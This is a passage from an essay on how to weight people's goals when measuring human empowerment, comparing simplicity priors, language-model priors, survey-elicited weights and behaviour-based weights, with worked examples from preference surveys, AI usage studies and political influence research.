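The halving comes from imagining that programs are written at random. If $U$ is fed fair coin tosses until they form a complete program, each program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The universal prior of $g$ is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that specify $g$. The largest term in the sum is $2^{-K_U(g)}$, and the sum equals this term up to a constant factor.

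Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gave such weights to all computable environments and defined a machine's intelligence as the weighted sum of its expected reward in each one. Each environment's reward signal defines the machine's goal, so their formula closely resembles the weighted score $I_p$.

Nobody seems to have proposed simplicity weights for measuring human empowerment. Xu and Rivera (2024) come closest in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. A footnote there suggests that one could draw reward functions from a simplicity prior, but the paper is about whether an AI system pursues goals at all. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to grade the goals an AI agent can handle, but does not weight goals by it. The case for using simplicity to measure human power therefore has to be adapted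 from work on AI systems.

### What simplicity would fix

Equal weights work only for a finite list of goals. If there are infinitely many goals, equal positive weights cannot add up to one, and anyone who can reach infinitely many of them with certainty has infinite individual power. Simplicity weights also work for an infinite list, so the designer need not decide where to end it. The coin tosses produce at most one program, so the weights $2^{-K_U(g)}$ add up to at most one, however many goals there are.

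Arbitrary combinations also lose most of their weight. If a thousand grains of dust can each lie in one of sixteen places, a typical arrangement takes about 4,000 bits to describe and gets a weight of about $2^{-4000}$. When two goals are unrelated, the length of their joint description is roughly the sum of their separate lengths, so the combination's weight is roughly the product of their weights, as Heitzig and Potham's additivity axiom requires.

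The switchboard example shows how this weighting helps. Suppose a language uses $a$ bits to say "the person is in room" and two more to say which of the four rooms. It uses $b$ bits to say "the switches are set to" and seven more to give the setting. If we ignore shorter descriptions for patterned settings such as all-off, the 128 settings together weigh $128 \times 2^{-(b+7)} = 2^{-b}$, the same as a single goal of $b$ bits. The rooms together weigh $2^{-a}$. If $a = b$, the rooms hold half the total weight instead of 3 per cent, and the policy that opens them scores higher. Adding more switches would not change this.

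Simplicity weights also need no survey, and no official or majority can give a religion's goals less weight because they disapprove of it. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter praise their test as "not anthropocentric" because it rests only on ideas such as universal computation. This is attractive in a test meant for any machine, but odd in a measure of what humans can do with their lives.

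Another problem is that no program can compute $K_U$ for every input, because a shorter candidate program may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish. Legg and Hutter suggest a substitute that also counts running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness instead generate programs from random bits, run them and average the results. Short programs turn up more often, so the sample already has the right weights. One could sample goals the same way, so incomputability is the lesser problem.

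### A constant that never washes out

$K_U$ depends on the machine, or equivalently on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every goal,

$$\left|K_U(g) - K_V(g)\right| \le c.$$

The proof uses a translating program $q$ that makes $V$ imitate $U$. Putting $q$ in front of the shortest program for $g$ on $U$ gives a program for $g$ on $V$, so $K_V(g) \le K_U(g) + \ell(q)$. Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives the reverse bound, and $c$ is the length of the longer translating program. Legg and Hutter regard $c$ as small for reasonable machines, and in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they fix one machine.

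A constant of 200 bits hardly matters when compressing a file of a billion bits, but it is much larger than the 30 bits it might take to state a goal. Each extra bit halves a goal's weight, so if one goal gets 200 bits longer in the new language and another gets 200 bits shorter, their relative weight changes by a factor of $2^{400}$.

Much smaller differences can reverse a comparison. In the switchboard world, opening the rooms scores higher as long as "the person is in room" is at most about one bit longer than "the switches are set to". In a language that makes it two bits longer, as an electrician's notation might well do, goals about rooms get only a fifth of the weight. The live switches then score −1.32 bits and the open rooms −2.28.

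In prediction, a poor choice of language matters little once there is enough data. A predictor using the universal prior on a computable sequence makes a limited number of mistakes, and a different machine changes that limit only by a constant. But a goal prior used as a scoring rule is not updated on data. No observation shows that "the switches are all off" deserved less weight, so the bias of the language remains in every score.

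Legg and Hutter justify their weights mainly by Occam's razor, which is also about prediction. It says we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits and gives 58. But goals are not hypotheses, and a simple theory of human wants can predict very complicated goals. For example, the short theory that parents want their children to do well implies millions of goals about particular children, schools and illnesses. Occam's razor may favour that theory over a more elaborate one, but only after someone has looked at what parents want.

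### Choosing the machine to get the answer

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can greatly change an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They mix the original prior with this environment, giving the environment nearly all the weight. The mixture still gives every environment some weight, so it counts as a universal prior. AIXI scores close to zero when the measure uses this mixture. By a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

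The same arithmetic applies to goals. For any goal $g^*$, such as "the lamp is on", we can build a machine on which the one-bit program 0 specifies $g^*$ and every other program consists of ten 1s followed by a program for the original machine. This machine is universal. Before normalisation, $g^*$ gets a weight of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and all the other goals together get at most about $2^{-10}$, so $g^*$ holds at least 99.8 per cent of the total. A prisoner who can only turn on the lamp scores at least −0.003 bits, while someone who can reach every goal except lighting the lamp scores about −9 bits or less.

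No sensible person would choose that machine, and Leike and Hutter call their own rigged machines unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. One could require short translators to and from a trusted machine. But translating from the original machine to the lamp machine takes only ten bits, and the translator back needs little more than descriptions of the original machine and of $g^*$. Any machine that favours a fairly simple goal would therefore pass the test. One would also still have to decide which machine to trust. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to settle this by weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another and looking for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists.

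Their paper also shows that a bad prior can make a learning agent too cautious ever to explore, but this matters less here because a scoring rule does not explore. Their proof that every policy is Pareto optimal is more relevant. For any policy and any rival, they construct an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival, so no policy does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. The same happens with human power if goals may concern whole histories. For example, opening a road helps people reach many goals, but it makes "the road stayed shut" unattainable. A simplicity prior over all computable goals gives that goal some weight, and nearly all of the weight if the machine is chosen to favor it.

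### A contented street

Rigged machines are an extreme case, but ordinary description languages also differ in the weights they give human goals. In a language that describes the world by the positions and velocities of particles, "nothing moves" is short, because it means that every velocity is zero. "Everyone on the street is content" is long, because its program needs a test that finds people among the particles, tells a street from a field and recognises contentment. Nobody knows the length of the shortest such test. If it makes the second goal's description even 1,000 bits longer than the first's, the first goal gets $2^{1000}$ times as much weight.

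In English, the sentence about the street has 33 characters. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because a translator from English to particle physics must contain definitions of people, streets and contentment. The theorem's constant is roughly the length of those definitions, which include most of what matters to people.

Yet English does not give the street goal the most weight either. "Nothing moves" has only 13 characters. At one bit per character, about what good compression of English text achieves, the motionless world still weighs around a million times as much as the street goal. Some trivial or terrible goals are short in both languages. A goal and its opposite also get similar weights, because a program for "not $g$" needs only a few bits more than a program for $g$. In English, "Everyone on the street is miserable" is two characters longer than its cheerful counterpart.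 Simplicity can separate coarse goals from finely detailed ones, but not wanted goals from unwanted ones, and a measure that uses it will mostly reflect whether people can reach a few very short goals.

### Letting a language model measure the length

The obvious repair is to use a language in which things that matter to people are cheap to say. A language model provides one. Such a model assigns a probability $P_M(x)$ to every sentence $x$, and an efficient code based on the model spends about $-\log_2 P_M(x)$ bits on that sentence. Using this as the description length gives the weight

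$$2^{-\left(-\log_2 P_M(x)\right)} = P_M(x).$$

A goal's simplicity weight under a language model is the probability of the sentence that states it. Since a goal can be worded in many ways, a designer would add up the probabilities of all its paraphrases. Otherwise, a goal would lose weight for having many common wordings.

This prior is informed by human data, because the model gets its probabilities from text that people wrote, including a great deal about what they want. If the designer puts "What she wants most is" in front of each goal, the weights approximate how often writers complete the sentence with that goal. The result is an elicited prior whose respondents are the people who wrote the training text. Counting letters in English also uses some human data, because speakers tend to have short words for things they often mention. But word lengths mostly reflect what people talk about,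 while the prompted model draws directly on what they say they want.

Written text would be an odd survey of what people want, because nobody chose the respondents and prolific writers count many times. A small religion whose members publish little gets a small weight, which is one of the outcomes equal weights were meant to prevent. People also seldom write down wants that seem obvious, such as being able to leave their own house, and a measure of disempowerment particularly needs to cover those.

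Researchers already use language models to weight or produce goals, though for other purposes. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot builds something with a human partner and uses a model to estimate how likely the partner is to have each possible design in mind. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar task with stacked blocks. After seeing only one action, the model sometimes gave every candidate goal the same likelihood, and in another case it wrongly narrowed 21 candidates to 8. These probabilities are beliefs about one agent's present goal, so they would make poor scoring weights for the same reason as the observer's belief about the woman whose roads closed.

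Other work weights goals for AI agents to pursue themselves, and these weights aren't meant to describe what people want. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples goals from a language model's distribution over sentences, usually after restricting it to instructions that make sense for the task. The agents in *MAGELLAN* (2025) choose from large sets of goals stated in language, based on how much progress they expect to make in learning them.

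*Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests how far a model's goals can be from people's. It compared the activities that 176 people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, invented for passing the time in a room full of household objects. Relaxation and household activities made up 32 per cent of the human answers and 3 per cent of the model's. Giving the model each participant's values and thinking style raised its share only to 5 per cent, and 74 per cent of its answers were then mental or artistic. With another person in the room, 58 per cent of the human activities involved more than one player, compared with 24 per cent of the model's with these profiles and 29 per cent without.

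Independent raters found the model's activities more novel and more fun. Lu and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings encourages this, because raters prefer inventive answers to ones like resting or cleaning. If so, the goal prior would depend on the developer's training choices as well as on the text. Using the model's gothe shares instead of people's could greatly change measured power. If a person who can reach every goal loses all the household ones, the loss is 0.56 bits when goals are weighted by the human shares and 0.07 bits when they are weighted by the shares from the model that had the profiles. Newer models may come closer to people, but a designer can only check that by asking people what they want.

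## Priors drawn from what people say they want

The main reason to ask people what they want comes from Amartya Sen's account of freedom. As Foster reports, Sen defines capabilities as the real freedoms to live in ways that people "value and have reason to value". A measure that gives every option the same weight ignores that condition, which is why Sen objected to counting options. Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who wants to be a civil engineer, but her society considers most occupations, including that one, unsuitable for women and closes them to her. Suppose instead that only civil engineering is closed, out of fifty occupations. With equal weights, Jill loses $\log_2(50/49)$, or about 0.03 bits, and she would lose just as much if the closed occupation were one she had never considered.

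A survey can show what people value, but it is less good at showing what they have reason to value, because people may want things that are bad for them or stop wanting things they could never get. An elicited prior therefore captures only part of Sen's idea, though it lets the people whose power is being measured judge what is valuable.

Researchers who study women's empowerment in poor countries have faced the same choice. Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement*, argue that every measure of empowerment requires decisions about values. They imagine a newly married Nepalese couple who want a child. The wife would like to finish university and get a job, but worries that she would have too little time for the child. Her husband suggests she give up her studies and stay at home. One researcher could call this disempowering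 because she would depend on him for money, while another could call it empowering because she would no longer have to juggle study and childcare. Gram and colleagues think averaging the two verdicts would make no sense, since the arguments behind them contradict each other.

A goal prior makes the disagreement explicit. Suppose that at home the wife would have a 0.1 chance of a career and would certainly have enough time with the child, while at university she would have a 0.7 chance of a career and a 0.6 chance of enough time with the child. With $\zeta = 2$ and equal weights on the two goals, staying at home gives her more power. If the career gets over 57 per cent of the weight, studying gives her more. The wife is an obvious person to ask how the goals should be weighted.

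Kabeer (2001), in *Resources, Agency, Achievements*, warns that measuring empowerment can itself disempower people if researchers judge achievements by their own values. Researchers still commonly do this. The National Academies' *Women's Empowerment, Population Dynamics, and Socioeconomic Development* (2025) reviewed frameworks for women's empowerment and found that those that specify outcomes often put the researchers' choice of outcomes first. It also notes that international indicators of reproductive rights track access to and use of contraception, but tend not to measure whether women can choose. A woman who stops using contraception because she wants a child would lower such an indicator.

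### Turning answers into weights

Few people could say how many times more they value health than fun, but most can choose between better health and more fun. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used over a million such choices to estimate what people value. It built on a survey that some of the same economists ran in 2011 and published in 2014.

The first step is to list aspects of life that people might care about. The 2011 survey listed 136, including health, financial security and freedom of speech. Each question described two options that differed in two to six of these aspects over the next four years. For example, one option might be somewhat better for a person's health and the other somewhat better for their sense of purpose. Respondents chose an option and said whether they slightly, somewhat or much preferred it.

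The next step is to estimate how much each aspect influenced the choices. Let $y_s$ be the answer to question $s$, from −1 for a strong preference for the first option to 1 for a strong preference for the second. Let $x_{js}$ be the second option's advantage on aspect $j$, also between −1 and 1. The economists fitted

$$y_s = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j x_{js} + \varepsilon_s,$$

where $\alpha$ captures any general bias towards one side of the screen and $\varepsilon_s$ is error. A computer picked the aspects for each question at random, which makes it possible to separate their effects. For small changes, $\beta_j$ is proportional to the aspect's marginal utility, meaning the value of having a little more of it.

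The next step is to combine different people's answers. The 2011 analysis pooled everyone in one regression, although the economists advised governments to estimate values person by person instead where they can.

A goal prior needs one more step, because weights must be positive and add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{\max(\beta_j, 0)}{\sum_k \max(\beta_k, 0)}.$$

Four of the estimates from 2011 are 0.42 for health, 0.32 for having many options, 0.12 for fun and −0.09 for power over other people. Their weights are 0.49, 0.37, 0.14 and 0. If a person could reach all four goals, losing the chance of good health would reduce their empowerment by 0.97 bits, and losing the chance of fun would reduce it by 0.22 bits. With equal weights, losing either would reduce it by 0.42 bits.

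Marginal utility has a drawback as a weight for goals, because it depends on what people already have. Benjamin and colleagues point out that people have a lot of what is easy to get and usually place a low value on getting more. Physical mobility, for instance, matters more at the margin to older people, who tend to have less of it. People who have always had clean water may barely care about slightly cleaner water, but losing clean water would be a disaster. Weights based on small changes could therefore be too low for freedoms that people still have. A survey could instead ask what people would give up to avoid losing something altogether, but the economists who ran the 2011 survey suspect that answers are less reliable for less familiar situations.

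### What Americans put first

The main sample in 2011 was 4,608 Americans, who were more often white, married and college-educated than the country as a whole. Some questions were about personal choices, and in others respondents voted on policies that would affect everyone in the nation. The table gives some of the estimates. A value of 0.46 means that moving a large advantage on an aspect from one option to the other shifted the average answer by 46 per cent of the scale.

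| Aspect of life | Personal choices | Votes on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of oneself and one's family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Being a moral person and living by one's values | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Many options and the freedom to choose among them | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| A sense of control over one's life | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Ability to influence the things around one | 0.23 | 0.19 |
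| Material standard of living | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Power over other people | −0.09 | not asked |
| Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power | not asked | 0.39 |
| Freedom of speech and political participation | not asked | 0.29 |
| Freedom of conscience and belief | not asked | 0.13 |

Family well-being ranked first among personal choices, followed by the family's happiness and health. Freedom from corruption and abuse of power ranked first in policy votes. Having many options also ranked high in both, so people seem to value freedom of choice as well as the things they would choose. The ability to influence one's surroundings, which is closest to what channel capacity measures, ranked 57th of the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of question.

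In the newer survey, 3,358 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, answered questions about 126 aspects. They first rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes from those levels, such as four more points for their family's happiness or five more for respect for their traditions. Family well-being, financial stability and health again ranked highest, mostly at 5 to 20 times the value of the average aspect. Life satisfaction, a standard measure of well-being, had only about twice the average value. In another version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues report the same three priorities from 896 respondents and over half a million choices.

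Respondents put their children's health first and status near the bottom, so they may have given answers that made them look good. Benjamin and colleagues checked this by having people rate how prone each aspect was to such bias. The ratings explained 15 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The economists who ran the 2011 survey also suggest that careful answers may reflect the preferences people would like to have. This could be an advantage for Sen's purposes, since people are more likely to have reason to hold a preference that survives some thought.

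Elicited weights can be very uneven. Children's health had 67 times the weight of the average aspect. In a list with nine average goals, it would hold 88 per cent of the total weight. A parent who could reach every goal except protecting their children's health would score −3.08 bits, compared with −0.02 bits for a parent who could reach every goal except one of the average ones.

### Goals that people invent

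*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people made up their own goals, whereas survey respondents choose from a list that someone else has written. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom with toys and other objects, and invented single-player games with a way of keeping score. The researchers collected 98 games and translated each into a short program to count how often people used the same building blocks, such as holding an object or throwing it until it lands somewhere.

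The games were far from a random sample of what was possible in the room. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. In a description language, "stack the balls" is about as short as "stack the blocks", so a simplicity prior would weight the two about equally, but a prior based on even a small sample of human goals would favor stacking blocks.

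The five most common building blocks accounted for 47.5 per cent of all uses, but half of the 126 building blocks appeared only once, making up about 12 per cent of uses. Statisticians often use the share of one-off observations to estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new. By that estimate, about one in eight building blocks used in further games would be new, and a prior based only on the sample would give these zero weight. People's goals in life are surely more varied than games in a bedroom, so a survey of a few thousand people could miss many of them.

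### What people want from AI

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its Claude models to an interview about what they wanted from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports on 80,508 people in 159 countries. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted each person's main hope into one of nine categories:

| Main hope for AI | Share of respondents |
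|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth and well-being | 13.7% |
| Managing daily life | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% |
| Building a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

Someone could use these shares as a goal prior, but they cover only Claude users who agreed to an interview, and each person counts towards only one hope. The answers also changed with the questioning. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would allow them to do, they spoke of things like spending more time with their families. A prior based on their first answers would have put weight on a means rather than an end.

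None of the nine categories is about keeping control over decisions. But when the interviewer asked about worries, 21.9 per cent of people mentioned losing autonomy or agency to AI. People rarely mention things they already have when asked what they hope for, so a prior based on hopes might give no weight to the losses that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. A designer could avoid this by also asking people what they would hate to lose.

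### Does policy follow what people want?

Political scientists have long used surveys of people's preferences to measure influence. The best-known example uses data that Martin Gilens collected on 1,779 proposed changes to US policy from 1981 to 2002. He estimated how much support each proposal had among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and recorded whether it took effect within four years. In 2014, Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded from these data that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence on policy, while average citizens had little or none.

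This approach treats a group as influential if proposals become more likely to pass as the group's support for them rises. But when two groups both favour a proposal and it passes, nobody can tell whose support mattered. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between support among middle-income Americans and support among affluent Americans, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly.

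Gilens had tried to avoid this problem by looking only at proposals on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the poorest and most affluent groups, this left 723 proposals. Support among the affluent was clearly related to what passed, with a coefficient of 0.46, while the coefficient for the poor was 0.02.

Enns reproduced these numbers but argues that they are misleading. Proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass, and they tended to have less support among the poor. Both among these proposals and among those that the poor liked more, proposals with more support among the poor passed more often. Combining the two groups made it look as if support among the poor had no effect, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Enns also generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which both income groups had equal influence, and Gilens's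 method still typically gave a coefficient of 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor.

After allowing for the difference between the two kinds of proposal, the coefficients were 0.31 for the affluent and 0.33 for the poor. This does not prove that the two groups had equal influence, because in further simulations a group with no influence still appeared to have some when its preferences were very similar to those of the group that did. Enns concludes that the data cannot establish which income group policy follows. In the same data, proposals with more support from the public as a whole passed more often, even after allowing for the positions of interest groups.

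Other researchers have also found more equal influence than Gilens did. Enns cites a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington, who compared legislators' votes on 77 issues in California with how residents of rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They did not find that lower-income residents were less well represented.

Attainment capability avoids the problem of agreement because it depends on what would happen if people pursued a goal, whether or not they want it now. A poll can supply the weights for this measure even if it doesn't show who caused what. But the choice of polls affects those weights. Gilens's data include each of the 1,779 proposals once and leave out anything pollsters never asked about.

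### Old answers and missing goals

What people want can change a great deal within a lifetime. In Gallup polls, Americans' approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 48 per cent in 1991 and 94 per cent in 2021. If goals had been weighted in proportion to approval, the weight on the freedom to marry someone of another race would have grown more than twentyfold relative to that on a freedom whose approval had stayed the same. A measure that still used the 1958 weights would barely fall if such marriages were banned.

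New surveys can keep the weights up to date, but then a score may rise because people want different things, even if they can do no more than before. Statistical offices have a similar problem with prices, and compare years by holding one year's prices fixed. A designer could compute both years' scores with the old weights and again with the new ones. Broad priorities may also last longer than opinions on particular issues. Family, health and financial security ranked high in both of the surveys of well-being, which appeared eleven years apart. But specific items still changed rank. The overall well-being of oneself and one's family came first in 2011 but tenth in Benjamin and colleagues' 2024 presentation of the newer results.

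Goals that nobody has thought of yet are harder to deal with, because surveying people again won't reveal them. One option is to generate goals that resemble the ones people have given. Davidson and colleagues built a program that learned to tell human games from scrambled versions, then searched for new games that scored well. They asked 100 people to rate the games without telling them where each one came from. When a new game was broadly similar in type to a human one, people rated the two about the same on all seven measures, including fun and creativity. Games of types that no participant had invented seemed less human and were harder to understand. The method can fill small gaps in a sample, but works less well for goals unlike any in it.

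A designer can also reserve some weight for goals outside the survey, as in Garnett's mixture of neutral and value-based measures. The 2011 survey offers some support for this, because people placed a high value on having many options without being told what the options were. A measure that counts only familiar goals would therefore leave out something they said they wanted.

### Other people's priorities

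Averaging across people creates a different problem, because it scores each person partly by what others want. In the earlier list, children's health has 88 per cent of the weight. A woman who has no children and wants none cannot reach the goal of having healthy children. If she can reach all nine other goals, she scores −3.08 bits, the same as a parent who cannot protect a sick child. The designer could count the goal as met for people without children, but would have to notice the problem first, and may not make such exceptions for less common ways of life.

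Minorities can also lose protection when weights are averaged. Suppose 3 per cent of a town's residents give half their weight to practising a particular religion and everyone else gives it none, so its average weight is 0.015. If everyone could reach all their goals before the town banned the religion, each resident loses 0.022 bits under the average weights. Under personal weights, each believer loses one bit and nobody else loses anything. Respondents to the 2011 survey valued freedom of conscience and belief only a third as much as freedom from corruption and abuse of power, perhaps because few of them expected to lose it.

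Separate priors for demographic groups would help only a little, because Benjamin and colleagues found that preferences differ much more within such groups than between them. Some preferences do differ by group, though. In 2011, people who attended religious services at least monthly ranked a sense of purpose 9th, while others ranked it 72nd.

Personal priors would solve this problem but would give no weight to freedoms that a person does not currently want. The woman who prefers to stay in her town would again be counted as losing almost nothing when the roads out of it close. Mixing personal, average and equal weights would partly protect both her and the believers, but no survey can determine the right mixture.

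### Who writes the questions

The same people can give different answers when the wording changes. Among the 108 aspects that the 2011 survey used in both kinds of question, having many options ranked 9th when respondents chose for themselves and 1st when they voted on a policy for everyone. Freedom from emotional abuse rose from 68th to 16th. A measure of what individuals can do with their own lives could therefore need different weights from a measure of how much power a society gives its members.

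Other changes made less difference. The economists compared questions with two, three, four and six aspects, and the estimates for personal choices correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. The broad order of priorities seems fairly robust, but a designer should not rely on small differences between weights.

The weights also depend on which aspects the survey lists. In 2011, the economists drew on philosophy, psychology and earlier surveys, and added ideas of their own. They divided religion into 15 aspects that non-religious people might also value, such as being around people who share one's beliefs. As far as they knew, no large survey had ever included the family's well-being or its happiness, which ranked first and second among personal choices. Copying an existing list would have given both a weight of zero. For the newer survey, Benjamin and colleagues started with over 2,000 candidates to make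 such gaps less likely, but they still had to decide which 126 to keep.

If an AI company wrote such a list to assess its own systems, it could leave out the goals its products threaten. Many people might not trust it to write the list. In a separate survey by Anthropic, only 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

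## Priors inferred from what people do

A designer who distrusts questionnaires can look at what people choose. Economists call preferences estimated this way revealed preferences. Anyone can say that health matters, but someone who spends Saturday morning at the pool gives up other uses of that time. People also make choices every day, while large surveys may be years apart. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, for example, tracks what people use ChatGPT for, and its October 2026 update covers messages up to September. People also act on goals that researchers didn't think to list. Library loans, for instance, would show a sudden interest in beekeeping even if no survey asked about it.

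### From choices to weights

Suppose a town has a pool, a library and a museum, all free and equally close. On Saturday, 60 of 100 residents go to the pool, 30 to the library and 10 to the museum. A noisy-choice model assumes that people are more likely to pick an option the more they value it, but don't always pick the best one. If $u_g$ is the value of option $g$ and $M$ is the menu, the share of people who choose $g$ is

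$$P(g \mid M) = \frac{w_g}{\sum_{h \in M} w_h}, \qquad w_g = e^{\beta u_g},$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably people pick what they value. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at high values they nearly always choose the best option.

The ratio of two shares equals the ratio of the weights, so the pool's weight is twice the library's, and the library's is three times the museum's. The goal prior is therefore 0.6 for the pool, 0.3 for the library and 0.1 for the museum. For someone who could reach all three places, losing the pool lowers empowerment by 1.32 bits and losing the museum lowers it by 0.15. With equal weights, either loss would lower it by 0.58 bits.

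These weights also depend on how careful people are. If $\beta$ were half as large, the same values would produce shares of about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. The data cannot determine $\beta$, because doubling it and halving every $u_g$ leaves the shares unchanged.

### Freedom as people use it

Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, builds behaviour into the measure itself. A game here is any situation in which the outcome can depend on several people's choices, and the measure describes how much freedom an institution gives people in a certain role, such as bus passenger. It is the mutual information between people's strategies and their outcomes:

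$$F = \sum_{\mu} \theta(\mu) \sum_{x} \rho(x \mid \mu)\, \log_2 \frac{\rho(x \mid \mu)}{\rho(x)}.$$

Here $\theta(\mu)$ is the share of people in the role who follow strategy $\mu$, $\rho(x \mid \mu)$ is the chance that this strategy leads to outcome $x$, and $\rho(x)$ is the overall chance of $x$. Channel capacity is the maximum of this quantity over all $\theta$, while Rommeswinkel uses the $\theta$ that describes how people actually behave.

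If each strategy always leads to a single outcome, $F$ is the entropy of the outcomes, which is higher when people spread more evenly over more outcomes. For the town's Saturday, $F$ is 1.30 bits, compared with a capacity of 1.58 bits.

Rommeswinkel's main example is the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. The law did not require passengers to give up their seats to one another, but drivers often made Black passengers stand for white ones, and those who refused faced arrest. Rosa Parks refused on 1 December 1955, as only a handful of women had done before her. Counted by options, a Black passenger had two choices, standing or refusing. If refusal always led to arrest, capacity was one bit, because her choice determined whether she stood or was arrested. But if one passenger in a thousand refused, $F$ was about 0.011 bits.

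The measure also distinguishes outcomes people choose from outcomes set by their circumstances. Rommeswinkel treats a passenger's race as a move by nature. If every white passenger sat and every Black passenger stood, outcomes would vary between passengers, but $F$ would be zero because race alone would determine who sat.

The low score fits the judgement that a choice between standing and jail offers little freedom. Individual power can also be low in this case, and calculating it doesn't require data on how many people refused. If the goal is to ride to work seated, and the police come whenever a Black passenger refuses to stand, her attainment capability for that goal is zero. However, a designer would need to put the goal on the list and know how drivers behave. $F$ does not depend on whether passengers stand out of fear or because they like it. It would also be 0.011 bits if refusal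 were perfectly safe and 999 passengers in a thousand liked standing.

$F$ can even rise when people lose their favourite option. Suppose 90 per cent of residents go to the pool, 5 per cent to the library and 5 per cent to the museum, so $F$ is 0.57 bits. If the pool closes and everyone splits evenly between the library and the museum, $F$ rises to 1 bit, while capacity falls from 1.58 bits to 1. Rommeswinkel's full ranking of institutions adds a separate term for how good each outcome is, so the closure could still rank as a loss. But that term comes from the policy maker's values, not from residents' behaviour.

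### What people ask AI systems for

Records of how people use AI systems are a newer source of behavioural data. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyses 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products over two weeks in April 2026. Software removed identifying details, summarised the conversations, grouped similar ones and matched the groups to standard lists of jobs and daily activities. The table shows the largest shares worldwide for Google's Gemini app and its AI search mode.

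| Activity | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Socialising, relaxing and leisure | 26.4% |
| Education | 20.7% |
| Work | 13.5% |
| Household activities | 11% |
| Personal care | 9% |
| Shopping | 5.2% |
| Professional and personal care services | 4.8% |
| Travel | 2.7% |

With these shares as a goal prior, someone who could reach every goal would lose 0.33 bits if they could no longer pursue education and 0.04 bits if they could no longer travel. But people ask an AI system for help where they expect it to be useful, and a chatbot can help more with writing an essay than with making a train journey.

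Iscenko and colleagues compared non-work conversations in the United States with how Americans spend their time. The share of conversations about government services and civic duties was almost twenty times the share of time people spent on them. For education it was 5.8 times, and for eating and drinking about one-eighteenth. Americans need more help with licences and tax forms than with dinner, but they surely don't care about them more. Dividing conversations by time would therefore make the prior worse, because it would put government services and civic duties at the top. Weighting by time would avoid this, but would favour whatever takes longest, such as watching television.

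A prior inferred from usage also depends on which product is studied. Fortune (2025) compared studies by two AI companies and reported that people used the consumer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT mainly for personal purposes, but Anthropic's Claude mainly for work. Usage of a single product also changes over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent of the total. According to a United Nations University summary of the same data, requests for information rose from 14 to 24 per cent. Such changes may come from new users or new features as well as new goals, so a prior based on usage logs could change even if nobody's goals did.

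### Whose choices count

Usage logs leave out people who do not use AI and give more weight to heavy users. Iscenko and colleagues found that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person had about 0.9 per cent more usage per person. The 20 per cent of countries with the lowest adoption produced 2 per cent of conversations. Within the United States, median pay across occupations was about $62,000 when weighted by number of workers and about $83,000 when weighted by conversations.

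Spending data have a similar bias. Suppose one household spends $90,000 a year on sailing and nine others spend $10,000 each on their children's schooling. If every dollar counts equally, sailing gets half the weight, although nine of the ten households spend nothing on it.

Chen, Rommeswinkel and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Consumer Freedom*, applied an entropy measure to American households' purchases from 2004 to 2017. They pooled the spending as if one representative consumer had decided where each dollar went, then scored how evenly it was spread across products. The index hardly changed until 2009 and then rose by 0.32 bits, equivalent to going from spending spread evenly over 80,000 products to spending spread evenly over 100,000. By design, the index ignores inequality. If one household buys less of a product and another buys correspondingly more at the same price, the score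 stays the same.

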